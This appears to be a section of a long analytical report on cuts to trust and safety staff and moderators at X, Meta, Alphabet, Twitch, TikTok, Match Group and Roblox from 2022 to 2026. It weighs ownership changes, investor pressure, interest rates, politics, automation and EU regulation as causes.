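From late 2023, the DSA required X to publish its moderator numbers. These figures appear in reports on the EU but seem to cover a worldwide team. X said in 2024 that its moderators did not work only on EU matters, and the trade news site Social Media Today treated the October 2024 count as the global total. The table includes both these figures and the Australian ones, with employed and contract moderators added together.

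| Date | Moderators | Change from previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2022 | 2,720 | |
| 31 May 2023 | 2,356 | down 13% |
| November 2023 | 2,294 | down 3% |
| Spring 2024 | 1,726 | down 25% |
| October 2024 | 1,275 | down 26% |
| Second half of 2025 | 1,059 | down 17% |

The 2024 figures come from X's own reports, and those for November 2023 and late 2025 come from Social Media Today. The May 2023 count is close to the November 2023 count, which suggests that X was counting roughly the same people for both regulators. If so, X kept most of its moderators until 2024, and most of the fall in their number came more than a year after the sale, although it lost its safety engineers almost immediately.

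In May 2024 the European Commission demanded internal documents from X about the first big drop in its moderation resources. The Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024) puts the cut at almost 20%, with the number of EU languages covered falling from 11 to seven. At the end of that month X revised its report, and the new total of 1,726 moderators in its *DSA Transparency Report* (2024) makes the cut 25%. The revised table lists at least one moderator for nine EU languages, but only two each for Italian and Bulgarian and one each for Latvian and Polish. TikTok reported 6,287 moderators for the EU alone, according to Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps*.

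Nearly all of the next cut was to moderators whose main language was English. X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2024 lists 418 fewer of them than in the spring. Spanish speakers dropped from 29 to 15 and Portuguese speakers from 16 to five, but German speakers rose from 59 to 69 and French speakers from 52 to 67. Regulatory pressure may explain this pattern, since the Commission had just asked about languages. The workload may also explain it, since Germany and France had produced 56% of the reports of illegal content that X received from the EU in the previous period.

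In the same report's breakdown by length of service, 422 moderators had spent less than a year in their current role. X was therefore recruiting or reassigning people while the team shrank. The breakdown adds up to 1,329 people, 54 more than the stated total, so X's figures are best treated as approximate.

The latest count comes from the first report on the Commission's common template, so a change in counting could account for part of the drop from 1,275 to 1,059. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that X had listed slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. They still rated X's periodic reports among the best of the eight platforms they audited. X did worst on a separate duty, logging individual moderation decisions in a public EU database. It logged almost nothing for the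 first 56 days of the half-year and labelled nearly all of its 218,000 entries as synthetic media, which can't be right. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams handle the two duties.

A smaller audience does not explain the smaller team. X gave its EU audience as 66.1m a month in its spring 2024 report, and the figure for the second half of 2025 was 64.8m, a decline of 2%. Over the same period the number of moderators fell by 39%. (The moderators serve the whole world, and X's user counts elsewhere are less reliable.)

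Regulation didn't stop the cuts either. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over content moderation, and X then removed more than 1,000 moderators in two years. By July 2026, the Commission had found in that case that X had breached the Digital Services Act (DSA) and had accepted X's action plan. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the plan deals with transparency and researchers' access to data. Neither the plan nor the DSA sets a number of moderators.

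### Why the safety staff shrank

Elliott's shareholder campaign in 2020 did not reduce Twitter's safety staff, as far as anyone can tell. The deep cuts came only once Musk alone controlled the company, which fits the view that control matters more than investor pressure. But his purchase also brought the debt, and separating its effect from that of his control requires some arithmetic.

Between October 2022 and late 2025 the company lost about 1,660 moderators. At $22 an hour, the highest US contractor wage that Barrett found at Facebook in 2020, they would have earned about $73m a year, though most were probably paid much less than that rate. The 224 safety engineers who had gone by May 2023 might have cost another $67m a year, assuming $300,000 each. The two groups together would have cost about $140m a year, or about an eighth of the yearly interest. The company-wide layoffs saved far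 more, about $1.2bn a year if some 6,000 employees cost only $200,000 each, which is about as much as the whole interest bill.

So the debt is a good explanation of the layoffs as a whole, and safety engineers seem to have been cut at about the same rate as everyone else. Their number fell by 80%, policy staff by 78% and the entire workforce by about 80%. Musk would presumably have cut safety engineering by more than the average if he had thought it especially wasteful, and by less if he had thought it especially valuable. He did protect the contract moderators, his cheapest safety staff, for a time.

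Other technology companies, including Meta, were also laying people off in these months, so some of Twitter's safety staff might have lost their jobs under any owner. But an 80% cut is too large for industry-wide layoffs to explain much of it.

The later fall in the number of moderators is harder to explain. The mass layoffs were over by then, and removing another thousand contractors saved perhaps $20m to $50m a year. X may still have cut them to save money, since its revenue had collapsed. In its risk assessment for the EU, X (2025) lists its "economic capacity" among the factors it considered in choosing further safety measures. But X also wanted to moderate differently. In a report under the EU's disinformation code, Twitter had described a "technology-first strategy" and argued that centralised moderation had always struggled with speed and scale. An owner who held this view might have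 cut moderators even if he had no debts.

### Hate speech and bots before and after the sale

Several research teams tried to measure what happened to the platform's content. For the first of their two studies, Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues compiled 49 hateful keywords from hate forums on Reddit. They collected tweets containing these words from five random five-minute periods on each day of 2022. They then discarded tweets that scored low on Perspective, a Google tool that rates how toxic a text is, as well as sexually explicit tweets. This left 4,437 hateful tweets. As a baseline, they collected about 4.9 million tweets containing the word "thing".

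The number of hateful tweets rose sharply after the sale, while the baseline stayed level. The team also followed 195 users who had posted hateful tweets in October or November 2022. Hate words as a share of these users' tweets quadrupled immediately after the purchase, then fell, but stayed above the previous month's level. This second result probably exaggerates the change, because if hateful tweets were more common in November, the sample would contain too many users whose most hateful days came after the sale.

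The team expected bots to decline because Musk had promised to remove them. They used Botometer, which estimates how likely an account is to be automated, to compare 2,677 accounts from the two months before the sale with 7,907 from the two months after. Scores for spam bots and fake followers rose, while scores for "astroturf" bots, which fake political support, fell. But the researchers calculated all the scores after the sale and could not score accounts that Twitter had already deleted. If Twitter had banned many bots by then, the earlier sample would understate how common bots were before the sale.

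A follow-up in the journal PLOS ONE covers January 2022 to June 2023, which includes all of Musk's time as chief executive. For this study, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk’s leadership*, dropped one common insult from the word list because people often used it without attacking any group. They checked 100 of the remaining posts by hand and judged 91 to be clearly harmful. The main results were these:

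| Weekly average | Change after the sale |
|---|---|
| Hateful posts | up 50% |
| Hateful posts, without the peak week | up 44% |
| Posts with transphobic slurs | up 260% |
| Posts with racist slurs | up 42% |
| Posts with homophobic slurs | up about 30% |
| Baseline posts | up 8% |
| Likes on hateful posts | up 70% |

These estimates are based on about 3,000 hateful English-language posts over 17 months, so the figures for individual categories are rough. Transphobic posts were very rare at first, and an outcry over a beer advertisement with a transgender woman caused a surge in April 2023.

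Likes on hateful posts rose largely because there were 50% more of those posts. Likes per post rose by only 13%. Likes were also increasing across the platform, but the paper gives that baseline increase as 4% in one place and 24% in another, and its weekly averages imply 32%.

Hateful posts started to increase just before Musk took over and began dismissing staff, so the cuts can't have started the rise, though they may have helped it last. Hickey and colleagues suggest that some users anticipated a change in the rules, but stress that they can't attribute the increase to any particular policy. Neither study tracks another platform over the same months, which would have shown whether hate was rising everywhere. Even so, the sale probably had something to do with the increase, because hateful posts jumped around that time and stayed high for at least seven months while ordinary posting hardly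 changed.

The longer study found no improvement on bots. The team identified about 4,000 accounts that appeared to act in concert, for instance by posting the same hashtags in the same order, and saw no significant change in how much they posted. Bot scores were higher among 100 random accounts from after the sale than among 100 from before it, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers gave more weight to active accounts. Posts promoting cryptocurrencies had been declining before the purchase and increased after it. Musk had said he would "defeat the spam bots or die trying", but he doesn't seem to have reduced them in his first seven months.

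### Musk's and X's replies

Musk disputed that hate had become a bigger problem. On 23 November 2022 he said that impressions of hate speech, meaning the number of times people saw it, had spiked briefly and then fallen below their level before the purchase. On 2 December he said they were still declining. He did not explain how Twitter had identified hate speech.

Musk's claim was about views of hateful posts and the studies counted the posts themselves, so both could be true. A platform can carry more hateful posts while showing each one to fewer people, and X's stated policy was to limit the reach of such posts, which it called "freedom of speech, not reach". Researchers had no view counts from before the sale, so Hickey and colleagues used likes instead. In 2023, when they had both, the correlation between likes and views was 0.61. If X had succeeded in hiding hateful posts, likes per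 post should have fallen, but they rose slightly. This makes Musk's claim doubtful without disproving it. X could settle the question by publishing its view counts for 2022. X did not immediately respond when The Independent asked for comment on the PLOS ONE study.

Under this policy, X restricted the reach of 475,708 posts for hateful conduct and removed 3,598 between October 2023 and March 2024, according to its European report. Software imposed 92% of the restrictions without human review. Users who complained about a restriction won 55% of the time, compared with 12% of those who complained about a suspension. Few users complained, and those who did are not a random sample. Still, this is roughly the error pattern one would expect from a policy that relied heavily on automatic detection at a company that had lost most of its safety engineers.

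The company's other main answer was Community Notes, which Twitter had started testing in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and a note appears publicly only if contributors who usually disagree rate it as helpful. The notes cost the company very little and don't require its staff to decide what is true. Social Media Today argues that the system fails on divisive subjects such as elections, because the two sides never agree and the note stays hidden.

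Community Notes may help against misinformation, but it is a poor substitute for most of what moderators do. A note under a threat or an image of child abuse does not help the victim, and the volunteers who write notes can't see direct messages. X has not claimed that notes can replace moderators for such material.

X has also pointed to how much it still enforces its rules. Twitter (2023) told the French regulator Arcom that in the first half of 2022, before the sale, it had required users to remove about 6.6 million items, 29% more than in the previous six months. In the first half of 2024, X removed or labelled about 10.7 million posts and suspended 5.3 million accounts, according to Digiday. The two content totals are not strictly comparable because the later one includes labels, but X was clearly still enforcing its rules.

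X calculated that 0.0123% of posts in that half-year had broken its rules. This percentage counts only the violations that X acted on, so a platform that never enforced its rules would report 0%. X's 2025 risk assessment has a similar weakness, because X itself judged that its controls had reduced most risks to a low or medium level.

### How much advertising the cuts cost

Twitter earned about $2.2bn from advertising in the first half of 2022. In the first half of 2026 X earned $710m from advertising, 68% less, according to figures that Social Media Today took from the results of SpaceX, which now owns X. That was also down from about $870m in the first half of 2025. Subscriptions have replaced part of the lost revenue, and X's head of product put them at $1bn a year in February 2026.

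Most of the lost advertising revenue disappeared early. General Motors suspended its advertising the day after the purchase, and other large companies followed within a week or two. On 4 November Musk complained of a "massive drop in revenue", blamed activists for pressuring advertisers, and insisted that moderation had not changed. If he was right about moderation, safety cuts can't have caused the first losses. The advertisers were reacting to what he was saying and what they expected him to do.

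By July 2023, according to Musk, advertising revenue had fallen by about 50%. X had by then lost four-fifths of its safety engineers but only about 13% of its moderators. Losing the engineers could have mattered to advertisers, who depend on software to keep their brands away from extremist posts. Musk had also made other changes that worried advertisers. In November 2022 Twitter began selling the blue tick that had marked verified accounts, and people promptly used it to impersonate large companies. He also dismissed many of the staff who sold advertising. Online advertising was weak across the industry that winter, but rival platforms recovered and X did not.

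Two events in November 2023 led to the next wave of advertiser departures. On 15 November Musk endorsed an antisemitic post, and the next day the campaign group Media Matters published examples of large companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi content on X. IBM, Apple and Disney were among those that suspended their spending. X sued Media Matters, claiming that it had manipulated the site to produce the examples. Later that month Musk told advertisers he said were trying to "blackmail" him, in obscene terms, to go away. A stronger safety team might have prevented some of the placements, but it could not have done anything about Musk's own posts.

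Moderator numbers fell fastest in the following year, when at least half of the advertising had already gone. This order suggests that lost revenue caused the moderator cuts more than the reverse. The decline since 2025 could have other causes, including a shrinking audience and the outcry in early 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot built into X.

No published study separates these influences, though the timing suggests that Musk's conduct and known intentions had the larger effect. But X now earns about $3bn a year less from advertising than Twitter did, and the generous estimate of $140m for the savings on moderators and safety engineers is just under 5% of that. If the safety cuts caused even a twentieth of the lost advertising, they cost X more revenue than they saved in wages.

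## 2022 to 2026: cuts at platforms that kept their owners, and the investors who asked for them

Meta, Alphabet, Twitch, TikTok and Match Group all cut safety staff between 2022 and 2025 without changing owners. They are therefore the natural comparison for Twitter, which lost 80% of its safety engineers within seven months of its sale. At Meta, Alphabet and Match Group, investors had also pressed management to cut costs. The founders of Meta and Alphabet could outvote those investors, but nobody at Match Group could.

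### Altimeter's letter to Meta

On 24 October 2022 Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, published an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's board. Altimeter owned about 2.5 million Meta shares, less than 0.1% of the company. According to *Less metaverse and more layoffs* (Botros, 2022), Meta's shares had lost more than 60% of their value since January, and its second-quarter revenue had fallen by 1%, the first decline since its listing. The company was meanwhile spending more than $10bn a year on the "metaverse", a planned network of virtual worlds.

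Gerstner argued that Meta had "too many people, too many ideas, too little urgency". The company had 83,553 employees at the end of June 2022, 32% more than a year earlier, according to Fox Business' *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending* (2022). He wrote that cutting staff costs by a fifth would only return them to their mid-2021 level, when nobody would have called Meta understaffed. The table compares his proposals with what Meta later did.

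| Gerstner's proposal | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| Cut staff costs by at least 20% | Headcount fell 23% from September 2022 to December 2023 |
| Cut capital spending by at least $5bn, to $25bn a year | It spent $28bn in 2023 and $72bn in 2025 |
| Spend no more than $5bn a year on the metaverse | The metaverse division lost $16bn in 2023 and $19bn in 2025 |
| Double free cash flow to $40bn a year | Free cash flow reached $43bn in 2023 |

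None of the proposals singled out safety staff. Gerstner ended with "We don't have any demands", and unlike Elliott at Twitter, Altimeter did not nominate directors.

### Whether the letter mattered

Meta fully adopted only one of Gerstner's three proposed cuts, the staff cut, and it had started on that before he wrote. It slowed hiring in May 2022. In September Zuckerberg told employees he would freeze hiring and restructure teams, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Shareholder Urges Job Cuts, Metaverse Spending Reduction*. By the time the letter appeared, the press was reporting that Meta might cut 15% of its workforce.

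Two days after the letter, Meta told investors that its costs would rise further in 2023. Its shares fell about 25% the next day. On 9 November the company laid off 11,000 people, or 13% of its staff, which was less than Gerstner had proposed and slightly less than the press had predicted.

The stock market played a larger part in Meta's second round of layoffs. On 1 February 2023 Zuckerberg declared a "Year of Efficiency", and the shares jumped by more than 20% in after-hours trading (Fortune, 2023). He owned about 13% of the company, so the jump was worth roughly $10bn to him. Six weeks later Meta announced another 10,000 layoffs, bringing the total to 21,000.

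Zuckerberg held most of Meta's votes, so he could safely ignore a letter from a small shareholder. But a falling share price was harder to ignore for long, because his own wealth depended on it and Meta pays its engineers partly in shares. In 2018 he had kept hiring safety staff after the share price fell 19%, but revenue was growing fast then. In 2022 revenue was shrinking, and the fall in the share price was more than three times as large. His control still let him choose what to cut, and he dismissed employees while continuing to fund the metaverse, which Gerstner had called "super-sized and terrifying".

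The letter may have contributed a little to these cuts by giving other investors a number to repeat. But the hiring freeze came before the letter and the larger market shocks came after it, so Meta would probably have made most of the cuts anyway.

### Meta's safety staff and budget after the layoffs

Meta has not said how many of the 21,000 people it laid off worked on safety. In September 2022, a month before the letter, it disbanded Responsible Innovation, a team of about two dozen engineers and ethicists who looked for possible harms in new products. The following spring, journalists using US labour filings counted more than 100 lost jobs in trust, integrity and responsibility, and at least 16 in Instagram's well-being group. Those jobs were about 0.5% of the layoffs, but this is probably an undercount because many integrity engineers have the same job titles as engineers elsewhere in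 the company.

Meta reported the same total of 40,000 safety and security staff in 2021 and 2024. Wagner (2021), in *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts*, noted that the total included contractors and had been just over 35,000 two years earlier. Zuckerberg (2024) repeated it in testimony to the US Senate. The unchanged total gives little reason for suspicion, because a safety team that grew and shrank with the rest of the company would also have ended up where it started. Meta had about 68,000 employees in September 2021, grew to 87,000, and was back to about 67,000 by the end of 2023.

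Meta's spending figures are hard to reconcile. In January 2024, Zuckerberg told the Senate that Meta had invested "over $20 billion since 2016", including around $5bn in the previous year. The company had already claimed more than $13bn by September 2021. If it had spent $5bn a year after that, the total would have been about $24bn or $25bn by the time he testified. If the total was close to $20bn, Meta had spent only about $3bn a year since September 2021. Both of his figures can be true if "over $20 billion" was a loose minimum. If the $5bn figure is accurate, Meta spent 3.7% of its 2023 revenue on safety and security, down from just over 4% in 2021.

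Nine months later, Meta's head of public policy in Canada told parliament there that the company had invested more than $50bn since 2016, according to openparliament.ca (2024). That would mean Meta had invested $30bn in nine months, so the official either misspoke or counted something else.

Meta doesn't seem to have published a comparable annual figure for 2025 or 2026. In late 2025 Rob Leathern, who used to work on advertising integrity at Facebook, asked publicly whether the company had cut safety and security spending by 30%. Bellack mentions his question in *My First Guest Post*, while reacting to news of an internal estimate that a tenth of Meta's revenue came from scams and other illegal content. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. If it was even half right, Meta earned more from such advertisements than it said it spent on safety. To remove them, the company would have to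 pay more staff and give up the revenue.

*The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners* (Motyl and Ellingson, 2024), written by two former platform employees, describes experiments in which Meta's researchers withheld algorithmic protections from some users for at least two years. Many of those users became less active or quit, while users with the strongest protections became more active over time. The article gives no effect sizes, and because the experiments tested ranking software, they can't show how many staff a platform needs. But they suggest that a manager who judges safety work by a single quarter's results will undervalue it.

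### The end of fact-checking in the US

Meta's next cut saved it little money. On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that the company would stop paying independent organisations to check facts in the US. Meta had said it spent about $100m on fact-checking programmes from 2016 to 2022, or roughly $17m a year, which is about 0.3% of a $5bn safety budget.

In its human rights report for 2025, Meta (2026) lists the other changes. It loosened its rules on hateful conduct to allow more discussion of immigration and gender. It now uses its software mainly to find terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and other serious violations, and has raised the degree of confidence required before the software removes a post. Meta acts on milder violations only after a user reports them. It also began recommending more political content.

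Zuckerberg admitted that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" in return for removing fewer innocent posts. The company's first figures show both effects. Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the US fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It also estimated that over the same period bullying became slightly more common on Facebook, and violent and graphic posts rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%.

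Meta replaced its US fact-checkers with Community Notes, which work much as they do on X, but kept its fact-checkers in the rest of the world. It asked its Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on moderation disputes, which countries to leave out of any expansion of the notes. The board published its advice in March 2026.

The obvious explanation is political. Donald Trump was about to return to the presidency, and Republicans had long accused fact-checkers of bias. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) argues that Meta relaxed its hate speech rules to win Trump's favour, and succeeded. Zuckerberg had also complained about over-enforcement before the election, so he may have already wanted the change. Either way, no investor had asked for it, and he didn't need to persuade anyone because he controlled the shareholder vote.

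### Meta replaces reviewers with AI

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would hand more content enforcement to advanced AI and rely less on outside contractors. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta reported that in tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Together the systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages.

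The last point matters because Facebook failed in Myanmar, where it had almost no Burmese-speaking moderators. Software can add capacity in a neglected language faster than a company can hire moderators who speak it. But Meta did not say how accurate its systems are in each language.

Meta then announced in May that it would cut 8,000 jobs, some of them on integrity teams, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. Klaric (2026) reports in *The Pulse*, citing a Reuters investigation, that Meta's leadership had decided to shrink teams by 60% because of AI before Zuckerberg changed his mind.

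Reports in June said that AI would replace 90% of content review at Meta. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) applies the figure to staff in its headline, but *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) describes it as a share of the workload for certain formats by the end of the year. AI was already doing half of the reviewing.

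The two readings can lead to very different numbers of jobs. Suppose 90 of every 100 decisions are routine and take a person ten seconds each, while the other ten take two minutes each. If software takes over all the routine decisions, it handles 90% of the cases but saves only 43% of the working time.

In November several Meta employees told The Guardian that moderation now depended on "skeleton teams". Some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to the newspaper's report, as quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Others said that the moderation software missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. Repro Uncensored,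 a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The count may have risen simply because the group became better known and received more reports.

Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, and that users can appeal. This is compatible with the employees' account, because the average can improve while results get worse in the cases they described, those in smaller languages or on politically delicate subjects. An outside audit that reported results for each language would settle much of the disagreement.

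Meta probably replaced reviewers because it believed the software had become good enough, and because it was reorganising the whole company around AI. Saving on wages can't have been its main reason. In January 2026, Meta (2026) forecast capital spending of $115bn to $135bn for the year, largely to support its AI work. Even the generous estimate of its reviewers' wages in 2020, $660m, is only about half a percent of that.

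### Alphabet, Twitch and TikTok

Alphabet, the parent of Google and YouTube, received a letter much like Gerstner's. On 15 November 2022 the hedge fund TCI told Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company had too many employees and paid them too much, according to Fox Business' *Activist investor TCI calls on Google parent Alphabet to slash costs*. TCI owned more than $6bn of Alphabet's shares, or about 0.5%. It pointed out that expenses had risen 18% in a year and revenue only 6%, PYMNTS reported, and it wanted Alphabet to reduce losses at Waymo, its self-driving car unit.

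On 20 January 2023 Alphabet announced 12,000 job cuts, about 6% of its staff. TCI's founder, Christopher Hohn, wrote again the same day that the cuts were not enough, according to Fortune (2023). He wanted a reduction of about 20%. Alphabet ended 2023 with only 4% fewer employees than a year earlier.

Gerstner and Hohn asked for similar cuts at Meta and Alphabet, both controlled by their founders, within a month of each other. Meta's workforce shrank by more than Gerstner had proposed, while Alphabet's shrank by only a fifth as much as Hohn wanted. The size of the investors' stakes doesn't explain the difference, because Hohn's was far larger. Alphabet's revenue was still growing, and its shares had fallen less than Meta's.

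Some small safety teams at Alphabet had large cuts, which company-wide percentages can hide. Jigsaw, the unit that built the Perspective toxicity tool, reportedly lost at least a third of its staff, and YouTube reportedly had only one person left in charge of misinformation policy worldwide.

Amazon has owned the live-streaming site Twitch since 2014. Twitch laid off more than 400 people in March 2023, including some who worked on trust and safety, and more than 500 in January 2024, about 35% of its remaining workforce. In May 2024 it ended the contracts of the nine outside experts and streamers on its Safety Advisory Council and replaced them with streamers from its own ambassador programme. Each council member had received between $6,000 and $12,000 a year, so dropping them saved at most $108,000 a year. Such a small saving suggests that Twitch no longer valued their advice or found them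 inconvenient.

TikTok cut moderators even though its parent, ByteDance, was not listed and no activist investor had campaigned there. It laid off several hundred people in Malaysia in October 2024, many of them moderators. In 2025 it told about 150 trust and safety workers in Berlin that software and contractors would take over their work, and they went on strike in July. In August TikTok put several hundred British jobs at risk, mostly in moderation, and said automated systems already removed more than 85% of the posts that broke its rules. It also said it would spend $2bn on trust and safety in 2025, the same as in 2024. If that is accurate, the company was moving money from employees to software and contractors.

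British trade unions accused TikTok of timing the announcement to defeat a vote on union recognition that staff in London were about to hold. TikTok denied this, and neither side's account involves shareholders.

### Match Group and its activist investors

Match Group owns Tinder, Hinge and more than a dozen other dating apps. It has had no controlling shareholder since 2020, so activist investors could threaten its managers' jobs, and three funds tried to. Elliott Management disclosed a stake of about $1bn in January 2024, and in March the company agreed with the fund to add two directors, including Spencer Rascoff, a co-founder of the property site Zillow. In July Starboard Value disclosed a stake of more than 6.5% and called for lower costs, share buybacks and, if these failed, a sale. A smaller fund, Anson, later began its own campaign.

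That same month, Match announced that it would close its live-streaming services and cut about 6% of its workforce, to save $13m a year. In February 2025 it replaced its chief executive, Bernard Kim, with Rascoff, who cut another 13% of staff in May.

Match's central safety team had disappeared by then. The Markup's *Dating App Cover-Up* (2025), the result of an 18-month investigation, traces the team's history through internal documents and interviews. Match built the team in 2020 under Tracey Breeden, who had led safety work at Uber, after members of Congress and journalists started asking about sexual assault by users of its apps. The company said it was investing $100m in safety as a recurring cost, about 3% of its revenue. Michael Lawrie, who ran a safety team at Match's app OkCupid, dismissed much of this as "safety theater". He had wanted more trained investigators and better tools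 for finding banned users who came back.

Match fired Breeden in October 2022 and laid off members of her team over the following months. In February 2024 it dismissed the last investigators and police liaison staff, and overseas contractors took over their work.

The final cut came only weeks after Elliott's stake became public, but the dismantling had begun 15 months earlier, before any of the three campaigns. Match's shares had lost nearly half their value between October 2021 and April 2022, and the board had replaced a chief executive who often talked about safety with Kim, who mentioned it once in more than a year of calls with investors. The falling share price had therefore probably caused most of the dismantling before an activist arrived. Elliott may have hastened the final cut, though The Markup names no fund and found no document linking Elliott to it.

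The reporters also tested whether Tinder kept banned users out. From April 2024 they created accounts and reported them for sexual assault. After Tinder banned the accounts, the reporters could open new ones with the same name, birthday and photographs. Since 2019 Match had recorded every user reported for rape or assault in a central database, but it used only phone numbers and email addresses to stop banned users from returning. Stephen Matthews, a Denver doctor, stayed on Match's apps for more than two years after a woman first reported him. In October 2024 a court sentenced him to at least 158 years in prison for drugging or assaulting 11 women.

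The layoffs didn't cause the failures in his case, which began earlier. It would be fairer to say that Match laid off the people who had been trying, with mixed success, to fix a system the company already knew was weak.

The company replied in a short statement that it takes every report of misconduct seriously and "vigilantly" removes and blocks accounts that break its rules. It also cited its identity checks, AI tools against harassment and portal for the police. It did not dispute that it had recorded harm for years without publishing the data.

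Investors had asked Match for cuts, but in August 2025 a shareholder sued the company in a federal court in California, drawing heavily on the investigation, Fortune (2025) reported. The complaint cites the shrinking of the safety teams as evidence, according to the Pulitzer Center, which supported the reporting. In December survivors of assaults also sued Match, according to The Markup (2025). If either case succeeds, Match may lose more than it saved through the cuts, but the damages will fall on whoever owns the shares by then.

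### Interest rates, politics, imitation and automation

Match and Meta both made cuts after their shares collapsed. Much of the technology industry also made cuts, partly because interest rates rose. The US central bank raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023. "Today, the cost of capital has radically changed," Gerstner wrote, as quoted in Tech.co's *Meta Investor Slams Zuckerberg, Pushes to Reduce Staff Costs by 20%*. Higher rates make distant benefits worth less today. If a safety team would prevent a loss of $100 in ten years, its work is worth $82 now at an interest rate of 2%, but only $56 at 6%.

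Interest rates can explain why companies with such different owners all made cuts in the same few months. They explain later cuts less well. US rates started to fall in September 2024, before Meta ended fact-checking, and Meta's capital spending was rising quickly at the time.

Political pressure, by contrast, fits the changes of January 2025, which saved little money and pleased the incoming president. Platformer also blames congressional hearings led by the Republican Jim Jordan, who attacked platforms for discussing content removals with the Biden administration. The hearings probably made misinformation teams a liability to their employers. But politics can't explain the 21,000 layoffs at Meta, most of which had nothing to do with moderation.

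Many people in the industry believe that other companies copied Musk. Platformer says that his example inspired Zuckerberg to follow more cautiously, and Zuckerberg said in a 2023 interview that Musk's push to make Twitter leaner had been broadly good. The timing limits how much Musk's example can explain Meta's first layoffs. They came five days after he dismissed half of Twitter's staff on 4 November 2022, but Meta had been planning them for weeks. Meta's second round of layoffs, looser rules and Community Notes all came later, and Meta has acknowledged that it modelled the notes on those at Musk's company.

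Meta's headcount fell by 23%. If Twitter would have cut as deeply under its old owners, the sale accounts for 57 percentage points of the 80% fall in its workforce. If Meta's second round of cuts partly imitated Twitter's, its first round of 13% is the better benchmark, and the sale accounts for 67 points. Using Alphabet's 4% cut as the benchmark gives 76 points. All three estimates suggest that the change of owner explains most of Twitter's cut. They cover whole workforces, not safety staff specifically, because Meta and Alphabet have not published a breakdown of safety staff comparable to the one the Australian regulator obtained from X.

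Automation is the best explanation for the moderator cuts at TikTok in 2025 and at Meta in 2026. Both companies said that software was taking over the work, and TikTok also claimed that its safety budget was steady. Automation is a poor explanation for the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, when companies dismissed some of the engineers who would have built better detection tools. Meta did not announce its more advanced reviewing systems until three years later.

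### The argument that EU law turned safety into compliance

Safety teams shrank at different rates, and European law may be one reason. The DSA, which EU legislators passed in 2022, requires reports on moderation and makes large platforms assess risks and undergo audits. Platformer argues that it also changed the purpose of safety work. Many safety staff had seen themselves as defending human rights, but after the law, companies treated safety as a list of legal duties for lawyers to tick off. "Platforms could simply relax" in the US, where the law demands much less.

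If this is right, we would expect companies to protect the teams that satisfy a regulator and cut those that don't. Staff at an industry conference in July 2025 told Platformer that their jobs had hardly changed despite the public retreat, because they were building age checks and tools to detect the grooming of children to comply with new laws. Match Group also fits this pattern. After dissolving its central safety team, it hired a vice president for trust and safety whose job was partly to comply with transparency rules abroad, and it had to file its first EU report in February 2025. X added German and French moderators in 2024 while cutting hundreds of English-speaking ones.

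Meta's fact-checking is a weaker example. The company kept its fact-checkers in Europe, where dropping them might have caused legal trouble, but also in Africa, Asia and Latin America, where the DSA doesn't apply. Meta asked the Oversight Board about press freedom and digital literacy, so worry about causing harm in fragile countries could explain the decision just as well as the law does.

The timing also weakens the argument. The DSA's main duties didn't bind the largest platforms until August 2023, after Meta, Alphabet and Twitch had made their first big cuts. Companies could anticipate the law, but there is little sign that it shaped those layoffs.

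TikTok fits the pattern least well. It planned its moderator cuts in Berlin and London when the EU's DSA and Britain's Online Safety Act were already in force. Neither law sets a minimum number of moderators, and a platform can argue that better software reduces the risk it has to assess. It still needs people to write the assessment and answer the regulator, even if it employs fewer moderators.

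## 2021 to 2026: Roblox, Reddit, TikTok and Pornhub after listings and sales

Roblox listed its shares in 2021 and Reddit in 2024. A private equity firm bought Pornhub's owner in 2023, and in January 2026 a group of investors took control of a new company that moderates TikTok in the US. As far as outsiders can tell, none of these events led to safety cuts on the scale of Twitter's. Roblox and Pornhub made their rules much stricter, mostly because regulators, prosecutors or payment companies pressed them to. Reddit and TikTok's US venture have published too little about their safety staff for outsiders to know whether the teams grew or shrank.

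### What Roblox's accounts show

Roblox is an online platform where people play games made by other users. S&P Global (2026) estimated that about a third of Roblox's daily users in 2025 were under 13, based on self-reported ages.

Roblox planned to raise $1bn in an IPO. According to Renaissance Capital's *Roblox discloses restated financial results ahead of direct listing* (2021), it instead raised private money in January 2021, at a valuation of $29.5bn, and chose a direct listing. Its shares began trading that March. David Baszucki, the founder and chief executive, owns all the Class B shares, which carry 20 votes each. They make up less than 7% of the company's shares but give him about 59% of the votes.

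Roblox reports one cost line called "infrastructure and trust & safety". The figures below come from its annual reports, the latest being its *Form 10-K* (2026).

| Year | Infrastructure and trust & safety | Change | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $456m | | 24% |
| 2022 | $689m | up 51% | 31% |
| 2023 | $878m | up 27% | 31% |
| 2024 | $915m | up 4% | 25% |
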